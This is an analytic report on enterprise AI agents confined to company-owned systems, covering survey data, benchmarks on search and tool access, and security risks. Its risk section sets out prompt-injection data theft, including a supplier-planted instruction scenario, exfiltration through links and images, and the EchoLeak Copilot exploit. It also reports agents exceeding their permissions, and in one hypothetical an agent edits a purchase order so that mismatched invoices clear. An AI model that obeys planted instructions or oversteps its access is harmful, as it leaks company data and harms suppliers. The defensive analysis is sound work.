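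Organisations often put conditions on what AI agents can access. Çıtak (2026), in *Only 16% of enterprises effectively govern AI agent access to core systems*, reported that 71% of organisations use AI tools that can access core business systems. That survey was for Saviynt, which sells access controls. In late 2025, a survey of 130 leaders by the consultancy KPMG found that 60% of organisations did not let agents access sensitive data without human oversight. Okta's *Survey* (2026) of 150 IT and security decision-makers points to the reasons, with 83% naming data leakage as a concern and 80% naming excessive access.

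Adoption figures vary even more because companies define agents differently. In Okta's executive survey, 92% reported widespread or moderate use of agents. The question described agents as autonomous systems that act without human intervention, but gave Microsoft Copilot as an example. Many people know Copilot as an assistant that answers questions and drafts text, so a company could report using agents without running anything that acts alone. ChapsVision's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* (2026) applied a stricter test. Although 51% of its respondents reported agents in live use, only 24% had deployed one that carried out tasks autonomously and used tools, or that worked with other agents.

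KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) separates the stages of adoption more clearly. Between late April and late May 2026, it surveyed 204 leaders of US organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue. It found that 53% of the organisations were deploying agents: 29% were scaling them across several functions, 18% were coordinating multiple agents across workflows, and 6% were developing or implementing multi-agent systems. Another 35% were running pilots.

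The share rose from 53% in May to 62% in September, but KPMG describes the September figure in one place as deployment and in another as "building, testing, or deploying" agents. Under the broader definition, the May share would already have been 88%, counting pilots. The September survey also found that 49% of organisations had defined high-risk situations in which agents may not make decisions on their own.

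### Incidents and withdrawn agents

A company may also switch an agent off instead of restricting it. The communications company Sinch surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries, and *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports that 74% had withdrawn or shut down a customer-facing agent after launch. The leading reason was exposure of customer data. Since 62% had agents in production, at least 36% had withdrawn one agent while running another. Withdrawing an agent therefore does not mean that a company has given up on agents or cut its other agents off from outside services.

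Companies with the most mature governance were more likely to have withdrawn agents (81%). Sinch says this is because they notice failures sooner. Similarly, in the Box survey, 60% of the organisations that rated themselves most advanced had experienced an incident in which AI showed a user content they should not have seen, compared with 46% of those at an early stage. Advanced companies also run more agents, so there are more chances for one to fail. A high incident rate can therefore reflect better detection or heavier use, as well as weaker safeguards.

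The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a survey commissioned by the agent-security vendor Zenity, found that 47% of organisations had experienced a security incident involving an agent. In 53%, agents occasionally or sometimes exceeded their intended permissions. EMA found that 65% of its respondents had seen an agent act outside its intended scope or authorised access. According to TechInformed, that 65% includes 29% that reported a measurable effect on the organisation and 36% that caught the problem before it caused material harm.

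None of the surveys compares incidents at companies that allow outside connections with incidents at companies that forbid them, so these rates cannot show whether confinement makes agents safer. The incidents in the Box survey could all have happened within company-owned systems.

### The surveys compared

| Survey | When | Respondents | Sponsor or publisher | What it asks about | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
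| Gartner | May–June 2025 | 360 IT application leaders | Gartner | Right to act | 15% considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents |
| Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, in Lichtenberg | July 2025 | 603 business and technology leaders | Workato and Amazon Web Services | Right to act | 6% fully trust agents with core processes |
| Stacklok | December 2025 | 300 senior technical leaders | Stacklok | Adoption; reach, indirectly | Software firms mostly connect internal systems |
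| Grant Thornton | February–March 2026 | 950 business leaders | Grant Thornton | Adoption, worded as data access; right to act | Nearly three in four give access, pilots included |
| Okta | March 2026 | 292 executives, 492 workers | Okta | Adoption; unapproved use | 92% of executives report agent use |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Published April 2026 | Organisations; number not stated | Zenity | Adoption; incidents | 47% had an agent-related security incident |
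| KPMG | April–May 2026 | 204 leaders, US firms of $1 billion or more | KPMG | Adoption; oversight | 53% have deployed agents |
| Box, in Virtualization Review | April–May 2026 | 1,640 IT decision-makers | Box | Adoption; data access | 96% want agents to have internal content, 36% have connected it widely |
| PYMNTS Intelligence | May 2026 | 60 technology executives, US goods firms of $1 billion or more | PYMNTS Intelligence | Right to act | 92% would grant look-up access only |
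| VentureBeat, in Plumb | July and August 2026 | 108 and 140 readers and panel members | VentureBeat | Right to act | 75%, then 56%, allow or plan some unreviewed changes |
| EMA, in Cequence Security | Published by August 2026 | 202 IT and security leaders | Cequence Security | Reach; permissions | 14% allow unrestricted outside connections through MCP |
| Sinch | 2026 | 2,527 senior decision-makers | Sinch | Adoption; withdrawals | 74% have withdrawn a customer-facing agent |

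Many of the sponsors sell products meant to fix the problems their surveys report. Cequence, Okta and Zenity sell security or access controls, and their surveys found weak control over agents. Box sells content management, and its survey found that agents need better access to content. These commercial interests influence which questions the sponsors ask and which results they publicise, though they don't make the answers false.

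The samples also favour companies that already use AI. EMA surveyed only organisations that were deploying or evaluating agents, and every office worker in Okta's survey had worked with AI in the previous three months. Official business surveys, such as those of the US Census Bureau and Eurostat, are a better check on adoption because they aim to represent businesses in general. However, asking whether a business uses AI measures only adoption. To measure confinement, a survey would need to ask separately whether agents may read from and write to systems that other organisations govern, and whether the company allows access to none of these systems, a fixed list of them or any of them.

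### How near-universal adoption and look-up limits can both be true

Nearly all companies could use agents and still limit them to looking things up, because an agent that only reads still counts as an agent in use. In Okta's survey, 92% of executives reported using agents, and in the PYMNTS Intelligence survey, 92% would grant only look-up access. If both figures applied to the same 100 companies, at least 84 would be using agents that can only look things up.

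The wholesale firms in the PYMNTS Intelligence survey use AI for an average of 35 of the 75 business tasks it covers. Three-quarters use it to produce or help with contracts and proposals, three-quarters to monitor security threats, and 70% to support revenue accounting. AI can draft a contract without permission to send it, so a company could use AI throughout the business while employees carry out every resulting action.

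Loose definitions explain more of the overlap. According to ChapsVision's figures, about half of the organisations that report having agents in live use have assistants or guided workflows instead. Such an organisation can truthfully report both that it uses "agents" and that they only retrieve information.

Some of the disagreement remains. KPMG surveyed US companies above the same revenue threshold in the same month as PYMNTS Intelligence, and 48% said agents were helping functions work together by automating workflows that cross them. An agent that could only look things up probably couldn't automate much of a workflow. In Grant Thornton's survey, 60% of respondents limit agents to moderate-risk automation, which also implies some action. PYMNTS itself cites separate research in which companies with agents capable of autonomous action had automated up to 95% of their work on collecting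 customer payments. Only six of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed described read-only access.

The type of firm may account for part of this, since the look-up result comes only from companies that deal in goods. Executives may also be describing a policy their staff do not follow exactly, as the EMA results on permissions suggest. The 92% is therefore better evidence of what executives at large goods firms say they will accept than of what agents at large companies can do. VentureBeat's August figure is also uncertain, but it suggests perhaps a third of organisations with autonomous agents already let some of them make low-risk changes without review.

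### Differences by sector and size

If confinement divides companies by type, then a company's sector and size should predict how it restricts its agents. Sector clearly predicts adoption. In Grant Thornton's survey, 81% of technology firms were scaling agents or had fully integrated them, more than twice the share across all industries. In Stacklok's survey, 19% of software companies had MCP connectors in broad production use, compared with 12% of the full sample.

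Use of a new tool can also vary more between departments than between industries. PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve* surveyed 60 technology executives at large financial, healthcare and media companies in June 2026. Between 81% and 95% of firms in each industry had broadly deployed or embedded recent AI tools in data and technology work. In supply chains, risk and human resources, most had gone no further than exploring them. The figures cover chatbots as well as agents, and they measure adoption, not the agents' permissions.

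There is much less evidence that sector predicts confinement. In Stacklok's survey, software companies were about as likely as the full sample to isolate their connectors from other networks (46% versus 47%) and slightly more likely to enforce regulatory limits on where data may go (44% versus 41%). They therefore seem to have adopted connectors faster without relaxing these two controls.

In VentureBeat's June survey, large companies were no more likely than smaller ones to keep human review of agents' changes. Of the 57 respondents at companies with at least 2,500 employees, 70% allowed or were building towards unreviewed changes, compared with 64% of the 100 respondents at smaller companies. With groups this small, a six-point difference could easily be due to chance. The result doesn't support the idea that large companies are more cautious, but it concerns whether agents can act without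 review, not which systems they can reach.

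## What an agent cannot do inside the boundary

Confinement can deprive an agent of information, actions, counterparties and tools made by other organisations. A company can make up for the loss of some of these more easily than others, so how much confinement limits an agent depends on which of them its job requires.

### Four losses on one invoice

Suppose agent (b), which can reach only the ledger, finds the bill for 120 pumps but an order for 100. The signed delivery note that would show how many pumps arrived is on the supplier's portal, which the agent can't open. The agent also can't see outside facts that nobody has entered in the ledger, such as today's exchange rate or a supplier's bankruptcy.

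Even if the agent works out that the bill is wrong, it can't file a dispute on the portal, or pay the bill through the bank once the supplier has corrected it. Giving the agent more information would not let it do either.

A counterparty is the person, company or agent on the other side of a transaction, in this case the supplier. Perhaps a buyer ordered the extra 20 pumps by phone and only the supplier recorded the order. The manufacturer's documents would not contain the answer, so the agent would have to ask the supplier. Finally, another company may sell a service that reads handwritten delivery slips better than any software the manufacturer has.

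The manufacturer can often bring information and tools inside. It could import exchange rates every morning, or license the slip-reading software and run it on its own machines. The bank and the supplier remain outside, so a clerk has to handle the steps that involve them.

### How missing steps add up

Suppose a task has *k* steps, and the agent can do each one inside the boundary with probability *p*. If the steps are independent, the agent can finish the task alone with probability *p*^*k*. With five steps, *p* = 0.9 gives 0.59 and *p* = 0.5 gives 0.03. An agent that can do nine-tenths of the steps would get stuck on about four in ten five-step tasks.

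Independence is unrealistic, because the steps of one task tend to involve the same systems. If a supplier keeps all its paperwork on a portal, its invoices may need the portal several times, while another supplier's invoices may never need it. Take 100 invoices with five steps each, or 500 steps in total. The number of invoices the agent can finish depends on how the outside steps are distributed:

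| Distribution of outside steps | 50 outside steps (*p* = 0.9) | 250 outside steps (*p* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Packed into as few invoices as possible | 90 finished | 50 finished |
| Independent | About 59 finished | About 3 finished |
| Spread over as many invoices as possible | 50 finished | 0 finished |

Clustering usually helps a confined agent. For example, 80 of the invoices might need nothing from outside, while each step of the other 20 has an even chance of needing something. The average *p* is still 0.9, but the agent finishes about 81 invoices instead of 59. If the manufacturer can tell the two groups apart in advance, it can send the 20 straight to clerks.

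The formula counts only tasks that the agent finishes alone, so it understates the agent's usefulness. An agent that completes four of five steps and leaves the last to a clerk still saves work, although the clerk may need time to understand what the agent did.

The formula also assumes that the agent never makes a mistake. If it gets each available step right with probability *r*, it finishes five steps with probability (*pr*)^5. At *r* = 0.8, an agent with full access finishes 33% of tasks and a confined one with *p* = 0.9 finishes 19%. At *r* = 0.99, the figures are 95% and 56%. The gap grows from 13 to 39 percentage points, so confinement prevents more tasks from being finished as models become more reliable, unless the company also moves more of the work onto its own systems.

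### Questions about recent facts

Most experiments on outside access turn web search on and off, so they measure the loss of information. The effect is large when questions concern events after a model's training. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) generated multiple-choice questions each day from that day's BBC News reports. For 14 days in February 2026, they put the questions about the United States and Canada to commercial chatbots with and without search. The chatbots answered 89% to 97% correctly with search and 51% to 61% without it, and each one's score fell by between 31 and 46 percentage points when search was off. Each question had five options, so guessing would score 20% on average, and the models could also infer some answers from what they already knew about a continuing story.

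When answers are harder to guess, models without tools lose nearly all their accuracy. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) has 335 questions that each depend on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days, such as a newly disclosed software flaw, and take several searches to answer. All 11 models scored below 2% without tools and between 28% and 43% with them. Human testers with web search solved 31%. Using a more capable model would not fix this, because its training would still end before the facts appeared.

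Search adds little when a model can already answer the question. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), models without search scored at least 98.5% on questions within their knowledge and 19% to 39% on questions beyond it, partly because they often declined to answer the latter. Search raised the scores of GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast on these harder questions to 83%. It barely helped Mistral Small, which searched on only 20% of the questions that required it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that search raised accuracy on claims about changing facts by 27 to 42 points, excluding cases where a model gave no answer.

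A model with access to search does not always use it. In *BlindToChange* (2026), GPT-5.4 ran no search on 58.5% of questions about demises, although it searched on 97.5% of them when set to high effort. Accuracy also depends on the quality of the search tool. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 48.6% without search and 70.1% with OpenAI's own search tool, but only 36.1% and 41.0% with two others. A company could therefore make its agent less accurate by opening the boundary to a poor search service.

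These tests may overstate the loss for a company's agent. With search off, the models had nothing to read, whereas a confined agent has the company's own documents. *CORTEX* (2026) shows how much the right documents can improve a model's answers without the live web. Its questions require a model to combine two documents from a fixed collection of 6,000. On questions where one document leads to the other, GPT-5.4 scored 47.2% from memory and 96.1% when given both documents. The manufacturer could recover much of the lost information by copying documents into its own systems, if it knew in advance which ones the agent would need.

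If the company copies the wrong documents, an agent that searches them can do worse than one that doesn't search. In another test, *LiveBrowseComp* gave six models a searchable collection from which the researchers had removed every document that supported the answer, leaving irrelevant and misleading ones. The models solved an average of 6.2% of questions in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26.1% when they had no tools. An invoice agent that searches the ledger for a missing delivery note might settle on a record for a different shipment.

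A company can copy published rules into its own systems more easily than news. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) tested models on the rules for shipping dangerous goods by sea. Search raised the score of GPT-5.4 Mini, a small model, from 32.2% to 81.9%, close to what large models scored without search. On one section of the test, search raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by only 5.6 points, at 538 times the cost. A shipping company that blocked search could avoid most of the resulting loss in performance by using a larger model or keeping its own copy of the rules.

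### Work in self-contained settings

Web search makes almost no difference to some engineering work. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) contains 26 long tasks, such as speeding up a database, designing an electric aircraft and training a small model to solve chess puzzles. Five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, attempted each task eight times with search and eight times without. Search raised the average score by 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.011 to 0.018.

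The agents used search in only 13% of the attempts where it was available, so they may have neglected a useful tool. To check this, Cole and colleagues told two of the models, on five tasks, to research earlier work before writing any code. These agents searched in 79 of 80 attempts, but on average scored the same as agents given the same instruction without web access.

The models usually knew the relevant methods already, and the hard part was adapting them to the task. Of 180 ideas from the web that reached a final solution, 132 also appeared in the same model's offline attempts. Search mostly supplied small facts about the software or hardware. One agent that had already planned a faster program for a graphics chip looked up the exact syntax of an instruction and had a working version nine minutes later. An up-to-date manual inside the boundary could have provided the same fact, as IMDA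 suggests for coding assistants.

The result applies only to self-contained tasks. The company's equivalent would be a code repository with all the data and software the job requires. Neither group of agents in *OWE-Bench* could download anything else, so the experiment does not measure what an agent loses when it needs a code library that isn't installed. The experiment also tested only reading the web, not taking actions on it.

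Tools such as search have small or mixed effects on how well models answer expert questions. *LiveBrowseComp* found that tools added only 5.8 to 9.0 points for three of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. *PRBench* (2025) compared models with and without search on 300 finance tasks and 250 legal tasks. Search helped o3 and Grok 4 Fast in both fields, and the largest gain was Grok's, from 0.325 to 0.374 on legal tasks. Search lowered the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both fields and hardly changed GPT-5's. The researchers attribute the losses mainly to models relying on outside sources instead of giving a cohesive answer. They ran each test only once, so the small differences may not be reliable, and the models are now a year old.

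### When a company's own data is the tighter limit

For many companies, opening the boundary would not address the main obstacle to putting agents into production. Le Fil IA's *Connecter les agents IA aux connaissances de l'entreprise* (2026), an AI-written summary, describes a survey of 300 data, AI and technology executives by MIT Technology Review Insights. On average, 34% of their agent projects reached production. The main obstacles were old data systems, concerns about security and privacy, and a lack of knowledge and context. Poor data sharing between systems was a major challenge for 55% of the executives. This finding agrees with Box's survey on access to internal content.

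OpenAI had a similar problem answering its own staff's data questions. An OpenAI executive said that a year earlier the company could answer only a very small fraction of them without someone stepping in (Kerner, 2026, *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark*). OpenAI then built an agent that draws on workplace chat, dashboards, data warehouses and stored files together. A company can administer all of these itself, so an agent can gain access to a lot of information without leaving company-owned systems. OpenAI now sells the agent but has published no benchmark for it, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

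Likewise, if the warehouse keeps its own record of deliveries, connecting the invoice agent to that record might settle the question of the pumps without the supplier's portal. In the *p*^*k* model, this raises *p* while the agent stays confined.

But a connection alone may not be enough. Lorica (2026), in *I think AI agents need a new data layer*, describes a billing dispute that requires subscription details, payment history and account activity from three systems. MCP can connect an agent to all three, but it doesn't establish what the data mean, which source to trust or which business rules apply. If the ledger and the warehouse show different numbers of pumps, the manufacturer still has to decide which record counts.

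Ritchie and colleagues observed that a small inconsistency in the data can make an agent fail even when it has all the access it needs. A customer asked for a graphics card from "Vortex Labs", but the simulated shop's database spelled the brand as one word. Three models searched for the two-word name, found nothing, and told the customer that the shop didn't carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspicious and searched by product name instead. Access to the open web would not fix this mistake, but better data or a more adaptable model would.

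### How extra tools can lower accuracy

More connections can also make an agent worse. An agent chooses a tool by reading descriptions of the available ones, which take up context, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) found that, on some models, 120 tools for a single type of cloud service took up more than 166,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process). With that many tools, Qwen3-Max took over 100 seconds to choose one and prepare its request. As descriptions filled more of the context, the model refused to call any tool in 19% of cases, up from 8%.

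Several studies have measured the effect on accuracy:

- In *HumanMCP* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash found the right tool 98.4% of the time among 10 tools and 88.2% among 100. The other small models in the test lost about as much.
- *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) reports a fall of 10 to 16 points when models received 100 search results instead of 10, and argues that the same problem affects tool choice.
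- *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found that expanding a scientific library from 100 to 500 tools sometimes lowered accuracy, because similar tools crowded out the right one.

*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites earlier work that also found that accuracy was lower when tool catalogues were larger or the tools were more similar. For the invoice agent, the equivalent would be 50 supplier portals, each with a slightly different way to look up a delivery.

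The effect does not hold for every model. *InData* (2025) gave models either 100 data-analysis tools or only the tools used in a correct solution. Smaller models did better with the short list, but large models did better with all 100. More capable models may therefore be able to handle large collections, although these studies do not show how well the newest models perform with hundreds of tools.

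A company can also show an agent only some of its tools at a time. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) has more than 18,000 tools, too many to fit in a model's context, so its agent uses a search function to find the few it needs at each step. Stripe's small default selection of tools serves the same purpose.

Tool overload is therefore a weak argument for confinement, because overload depends on how many tools the model is given at once, regardless of who governs them. A company's own systems can easily supply too many, while an agent with two outside tools would have little trouble choosing between them.

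*OSWorld-MCP* (2025) compared agents that operated a computer only through its screen with agents that also had ready-made tools. The tools generally raised accuracy and reduced the number of steps, but helped less on very complex tasks that required several tools together. The comparison did not measure how much performance is lost when a company rules out tools that run on another organisation's servers.

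### Where the gap is large, small or unmeasured

None of these experiments compared an agent's performance with and without the ability to pay, order from or file something with another organisation, so they do not measure the effect of removing these actions. A direct test would run agents (b) and (d) on the same month's invoices and compare how many each finished, how many errors each made and how much time clerks spent on the unfinished ones.

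Evidence on counterparties is also indirect. *InteractComp* (2025) gave models ambiguous questions that they could not resolve without more details. Models that could only search scored between 6.7% and 9.5%, while the best model that could only ask for clarification scored 25.2%. When o3 received all the missing details at the start, it scored 71.5%. Web search is therefore a poor substitute for asking someone who has the missing details. A real supplier may answer more slowly, and it has an interest in defending its bill.

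| Kind of work | Example for the invoice agent | Cost of confinement |
|---|---|---|
| Recent or changing outside facts | Checking whether a supplier went bankrupt this week | Large, often 20 points or more |
| Published rules | Finding the shipping class of a chemical | Large for some small models, but a local copy could avoid much of it |
| Self-contained engineering | Speeding up the company's own invoice software | Close to zero for web search |
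| Expert finance and legal questions | Judging whether a contract allows a late fee | Small and mixed in 2025 models |
| Outside actions | Paying a bill | Unmeasured |
| Dealing with counterparties | Asking why a supplier billed for 120 pumps | Not measured directly, but probably large when only the counterparty knows the answer |
| Tools that others host | Reading handwritten delivery slips | Unmeasured |

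A small loss of information can still leave a job unfinished. If every invoice ends with a payment through the bank, agent (b) has *p* = 0 for that step and cannot finish the job alone, however capable the model is. It could check every bill and prepare every payment correctly, but a clerk would still have to send the money.

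## Which risks confinement removes and which remain

Confining the agent means that clerks must make the payments and fetch the delivery notes, but it protects the manufacturer from some kinds of harm an agent can cause, mainly data theft by outsiders. Other risks stay the same because they begin with the company's own staff, records and permissions.

### From a hidden instruction to stolen data

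A hidden instruction does no damage on its own. For a dishonest supplier to steal data through agent (d), five things have to happen:

1. The supplier puts an instruction in an email or on its portal, for example to report what the manufacturer pays its other suppliers for pumps.
2. The agent opens the email or page during its normal work, and the harness passes the text to the model along with the clerk's request.
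3. The model follows the instruction.
4. The agent uses its access to the ledger to look up the prices.
5. The agent sends the prices somewhere the supplier can read them, such as a comment on the portal.

Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that this kind of data theft requires three conditions: the agent has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker could control, and it can communicate with the outside. If any condition is missing, the theft fails even when the model follows the attacker's instructions. The conditions are useful for judging confinement because they depend on what an agent can reach, not on how well its model resists deception.

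Only step 3 depends on the model. Models don't obey every hidden instruction, and vendors sell filters that are meant to catch the attacks. Willison distrusts these filters and considers a 95% detection rate a failing grade in security. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^*n*, which is 51% after 14 attempts and 95% after 60. A supplier could easily send 60 emails in a year.

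Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that blocks one wording will probably block it again, and an attacker who can see which attempts work will adapt. A company therefore can't easily apply the attack success rates that AI developers publish for their models to its own agent without knowing how many attempts the testers made, whether they could adapt, and which safeguards were on. If an agent has no channel to the outside, the secrecy of the company's data does not depend on how often attacks succeed.

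### The three conditions in the invoice agent

| Condition | (a) | (b) | (c) | (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Ledger | Ledger | Ledger | Ledger |
| Untrusted text | A little, copied in by clerks | A little, copied in by clerks | Supplier emails | Supplier emails and portals |
| Channel to the outside | None | None by design | None by design | Portals and payments |

All four agents can read private data, because they need the ledger to check bills. Agents (a) and (b) are confined to the ledger, which removes the channel to the outside and most of the untrusted text. Agent (c) also has no outside channel, but it reads whatever suppliers send, so the lack of a channel is the only thing protecting the manufacturer's data. Agent (d) meets all three conditions, since it has private data, reads untrusted text and can send information outside.

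Relying on an agent's lack of a channel to the outside is risky because channels are easy to overlook. Willison points out that a tool can leak data through any web request, including one that only loads an image, or by giving the user a link to click. The address in the request can contain the stolen data, and whoever runs the server at that address can read it. If the clerk's chat window loads images from the web, agent (c) has such a channel even though nobody gave it a tool for sending messages.

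Agent (b) might also be able to reach suppliers through the ledger. Some accounting software emails suppliers a notice of each payment. If that notice includes a comment field that the agent can edit, the agent can send text to a supplier by writing to the ledger. To confirm that an agent is confined, the manufacturer would therefore have to check where its own systems send data, as well as which tools the agent has.

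Willison's three conditions describe data theft, but fraud doesn't require all three. If an email tricks agent (c) into approving a false bill, the company's normal payment run will send the money. The attack needs untrusted text and permission to write to the ledger, but the agent never has to contact anyone outside. Agent (c) could therefore be well protected against data theft but still vulnerable to fraud. Removing its write permission would prevent the false approval, although the email might still lead the agent to tell the clerk that the bill was correct.

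### Outsiders' text in the company's own systems

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, illustrates how an attack can work when an agent reads only company-owned systems. Copilot can access a company's emails, stored files, workplace chats and internal documents, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. These count as company-owned systems because the company administers them, even though Microsoft hosts them.

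In January 2025, the security researchers Aim Labs told Microsoft about a Copilot flaw now known as EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral's case study, *EchoLeak*, explains that an outsider with no account could extract a company's data by sending a single crafted email, without any employee clicking on anything. The attack evaded Microsoft's filter for hidden instructions and a second safeguard that removed links from Copilot's answers. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and had fixed it by June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence that criminals had used it.

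Willison (2025) noted that EchoLeak met all three conditions. The private data and the untrusted email were both in systems the company administered, and the way Copilot displayed its answers provided the channel to the outside. In the more common version of this attack, which Willison had already seen in about a dozen products, the model puts private data in a link's address, and the data leaves when a user clicks the link.

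Copilot also had a permission system meant to stop users from seeing unauthorized documents. It did not help, because the employee who received the email was authorized to see the data. The researchers argued that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. This is the same idea as David C's rule about lowering a model's privileges.

Restricting Copilot to reading company-owned systems did not prevent the attack, but blocking its answers from contacting outside addresses would have. Willison lists more than a dozen earlier cases in products such as ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat, and reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the channel to outside addresses. They could hardly have removed either of the other conditions, because an office assistant that can't read email or company files would be of little use.

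Outsiders' text can enter through more than email. Customers write support tickets, applicants send CVs, business partners edit shared files, and software projects often let anyone report a bug. Willison describes a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting service, that met all three conditions by itself. It could read bug reports from strangers, open the company's private code and publish proposed changes where the strangers could see them. A company administers its own GitHub projects, so an agent using this connector might never leave company-owned systems.

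The record of who wrote a text can also be lost when a clerk copies it into the ledger or one agent summarises an email for another. The next agent then finds the supplier's words in a company record and has no reason to treat them differently from the clerk's own. In the Era by Eon benchmark, instructions planted in company records misled every model at least once.

Companies that import outside information to make confined agents more useful may also import untrusted text. A daily table of exchange rates is fairly safe because ordinary software can check that it contains only currency codes and numbers. A supplier's catalogue contains free text, so a copy on the company's own server is no more trustworthy than the original. The copy is still safer than live web access in one way, because the agent can read it without contacting an outside server.

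### Mistakes, misuse and overreach inside the boundary

Confining an agent to company systems does not stop it from exposing files that have the wrong permissions. Suppose the personnel department saves a salary list in a folder that the whole company can open. Nobody notices, because the finance clerks have no reason to look there. An agent that searches everything a clerk can open might find the list and quote from it when the clerk asks about labour costs, even if the agent has no outside access. The incidents in the Box survey, in which AI showed users content they should not have seen, could have happened this way.

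An agent can also exceed its task with permissions that the company meant it to have. If a clerk tells agent (b) to clear all the mismatched invoices by Friday, the agent might change a purchase order from 100 pumps to 120 to match the invoice. The manufacturer would then pay for 20 pumps it may never have received. Least privilege would help, because checking invoices does not require permission to edit purchase orders. A rule that someone else must approve such a change would also help. Neither measure involves restricting outside access.

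Employees can also misuse an agent deliberately. A clerk could ask agent (b) to approve bills from a relative's company, or have it compile every supplier's prices and then carry the list out on paper for a competitor. Confinement keeps outsiders away from the agent, but the clerk is an authorized user. An outsider who takes over the clerk's computer can give the agent the same orders.

Attackers did something similar in October 2026 at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and stole about $6.3 billion. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises the company's report. In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a fake version of a common developer tool. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already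 learned what the engineer did and who the engineer's colleagues were.

In September, the attackers posed as recruiters and approached a second engineer. After several interviews, they asked the engineer to take a coding test that contained malware, and the engineer downloaded it to a work computer. On 20 October, they used this computer to reach one of Binance's internal AI tools, and through it compromised the computers of two wallet engineers, including the engineer from June. On that engineer's computer, they found a token, a stored credential that let its holder install software on Binance's servers.

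Nine days later, the attackers used the stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers from Binance's wallets, according to Constantin (2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). Within four minutes, they had taken 233 million units of the currency XRP from five wallets, and they then took other currencies. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*), but North Korea denies the accusation.

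The AI tool was only one step in this attack. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the victim's use of AI was new, rather than the attacker's. Segal described the other steps as conventional, including the fake recruiter, the reuse of stolen credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and said none required a model. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the tool gave one employee's computer more access than it should have.

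Keeping the tool away from outside services would probably not have prevented the theft, because the attackers reached it from an employee's computer and used it to get to other computers inside the company. Narrower permissions could have stopped them from using the tool to reach colleagues' machines or the token to install software. Segal also recommends running unknown code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. That is confinement too, but it would have isolated the fake coding test rather than Binance's AI.

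The "internal AI tool" may not have been an agent in the sense of a model working in a loop with tools, but the case is still a warning for any company that gives an internal agent broad powers assuming outsiders can't reach it. For the manufacturer, a clerk's approval would be little protection if the attacker was using that clerk's computer. Approval from a second person on a different machine would be better.

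### Harm that arrives through outside software

A company that confines its agents still depends on software that other companies write. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into the business systems of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they got in through third-party software for sales, personnel and IT, not through Claude. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salary information, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

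Anthropic confirmed that the agents had accessed a limited set of its systems but said they never reached source code, model weights (the trained parameters that make up a model) or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day. Chowdhary describes the test as part of a programme in which Anthropic lets outside researchers look for weaknesses. The two companies disagree about how serious the findings were and whether Cathedral disclosed all of its testing.

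The agents in this case belonged to the intruder, so confining Anthropic's own agents would not have kept them out. They entered the kind of software that a company rents and administers, which is inside the boundary under this report's test of ownership. An intruder who can edit records in the personnel or sales software can also leave instructions there for the company's confined agents to read.

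In the August 2025 breach of Salesloft, a sales-software company, the outside connection itself gave the attackers access. Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent, talks to visitors on customers' websites. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their sales records, and Salesloft held the tokens for those connections. Attackers stole the tokens and used them to copy records from hundreds of companies. Google's threat-intelligence researchers found that the attackers then searched the records for passwords and keys to other systems.

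The attackers did not use prompt injection, and a perfectly reliable model would not have prevented this theft. A company that had not connected Drift to its sales records had no token for the attackers to steal from Salesloft. Confinement would have prevented the loss if the company had treated Drift as an external service rather than as another piece of rented software. Each outside connection can give another organisation credentials for the company's data, and the company then depends on how well that organisation protects them.

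### Harm to people outside the company

Confinement protects everyone a company's agents might otherwise reach, though companies usually focus on how it protects them. Agent (d) could overload a supplier's portal with requests, file a baseless dispute or reveal one supplier's prices to another. The suppliers would bear much of the harm, and they have no say in the agent's permissions. A confined agent's mistakes mostly harm the company that chose its settings.

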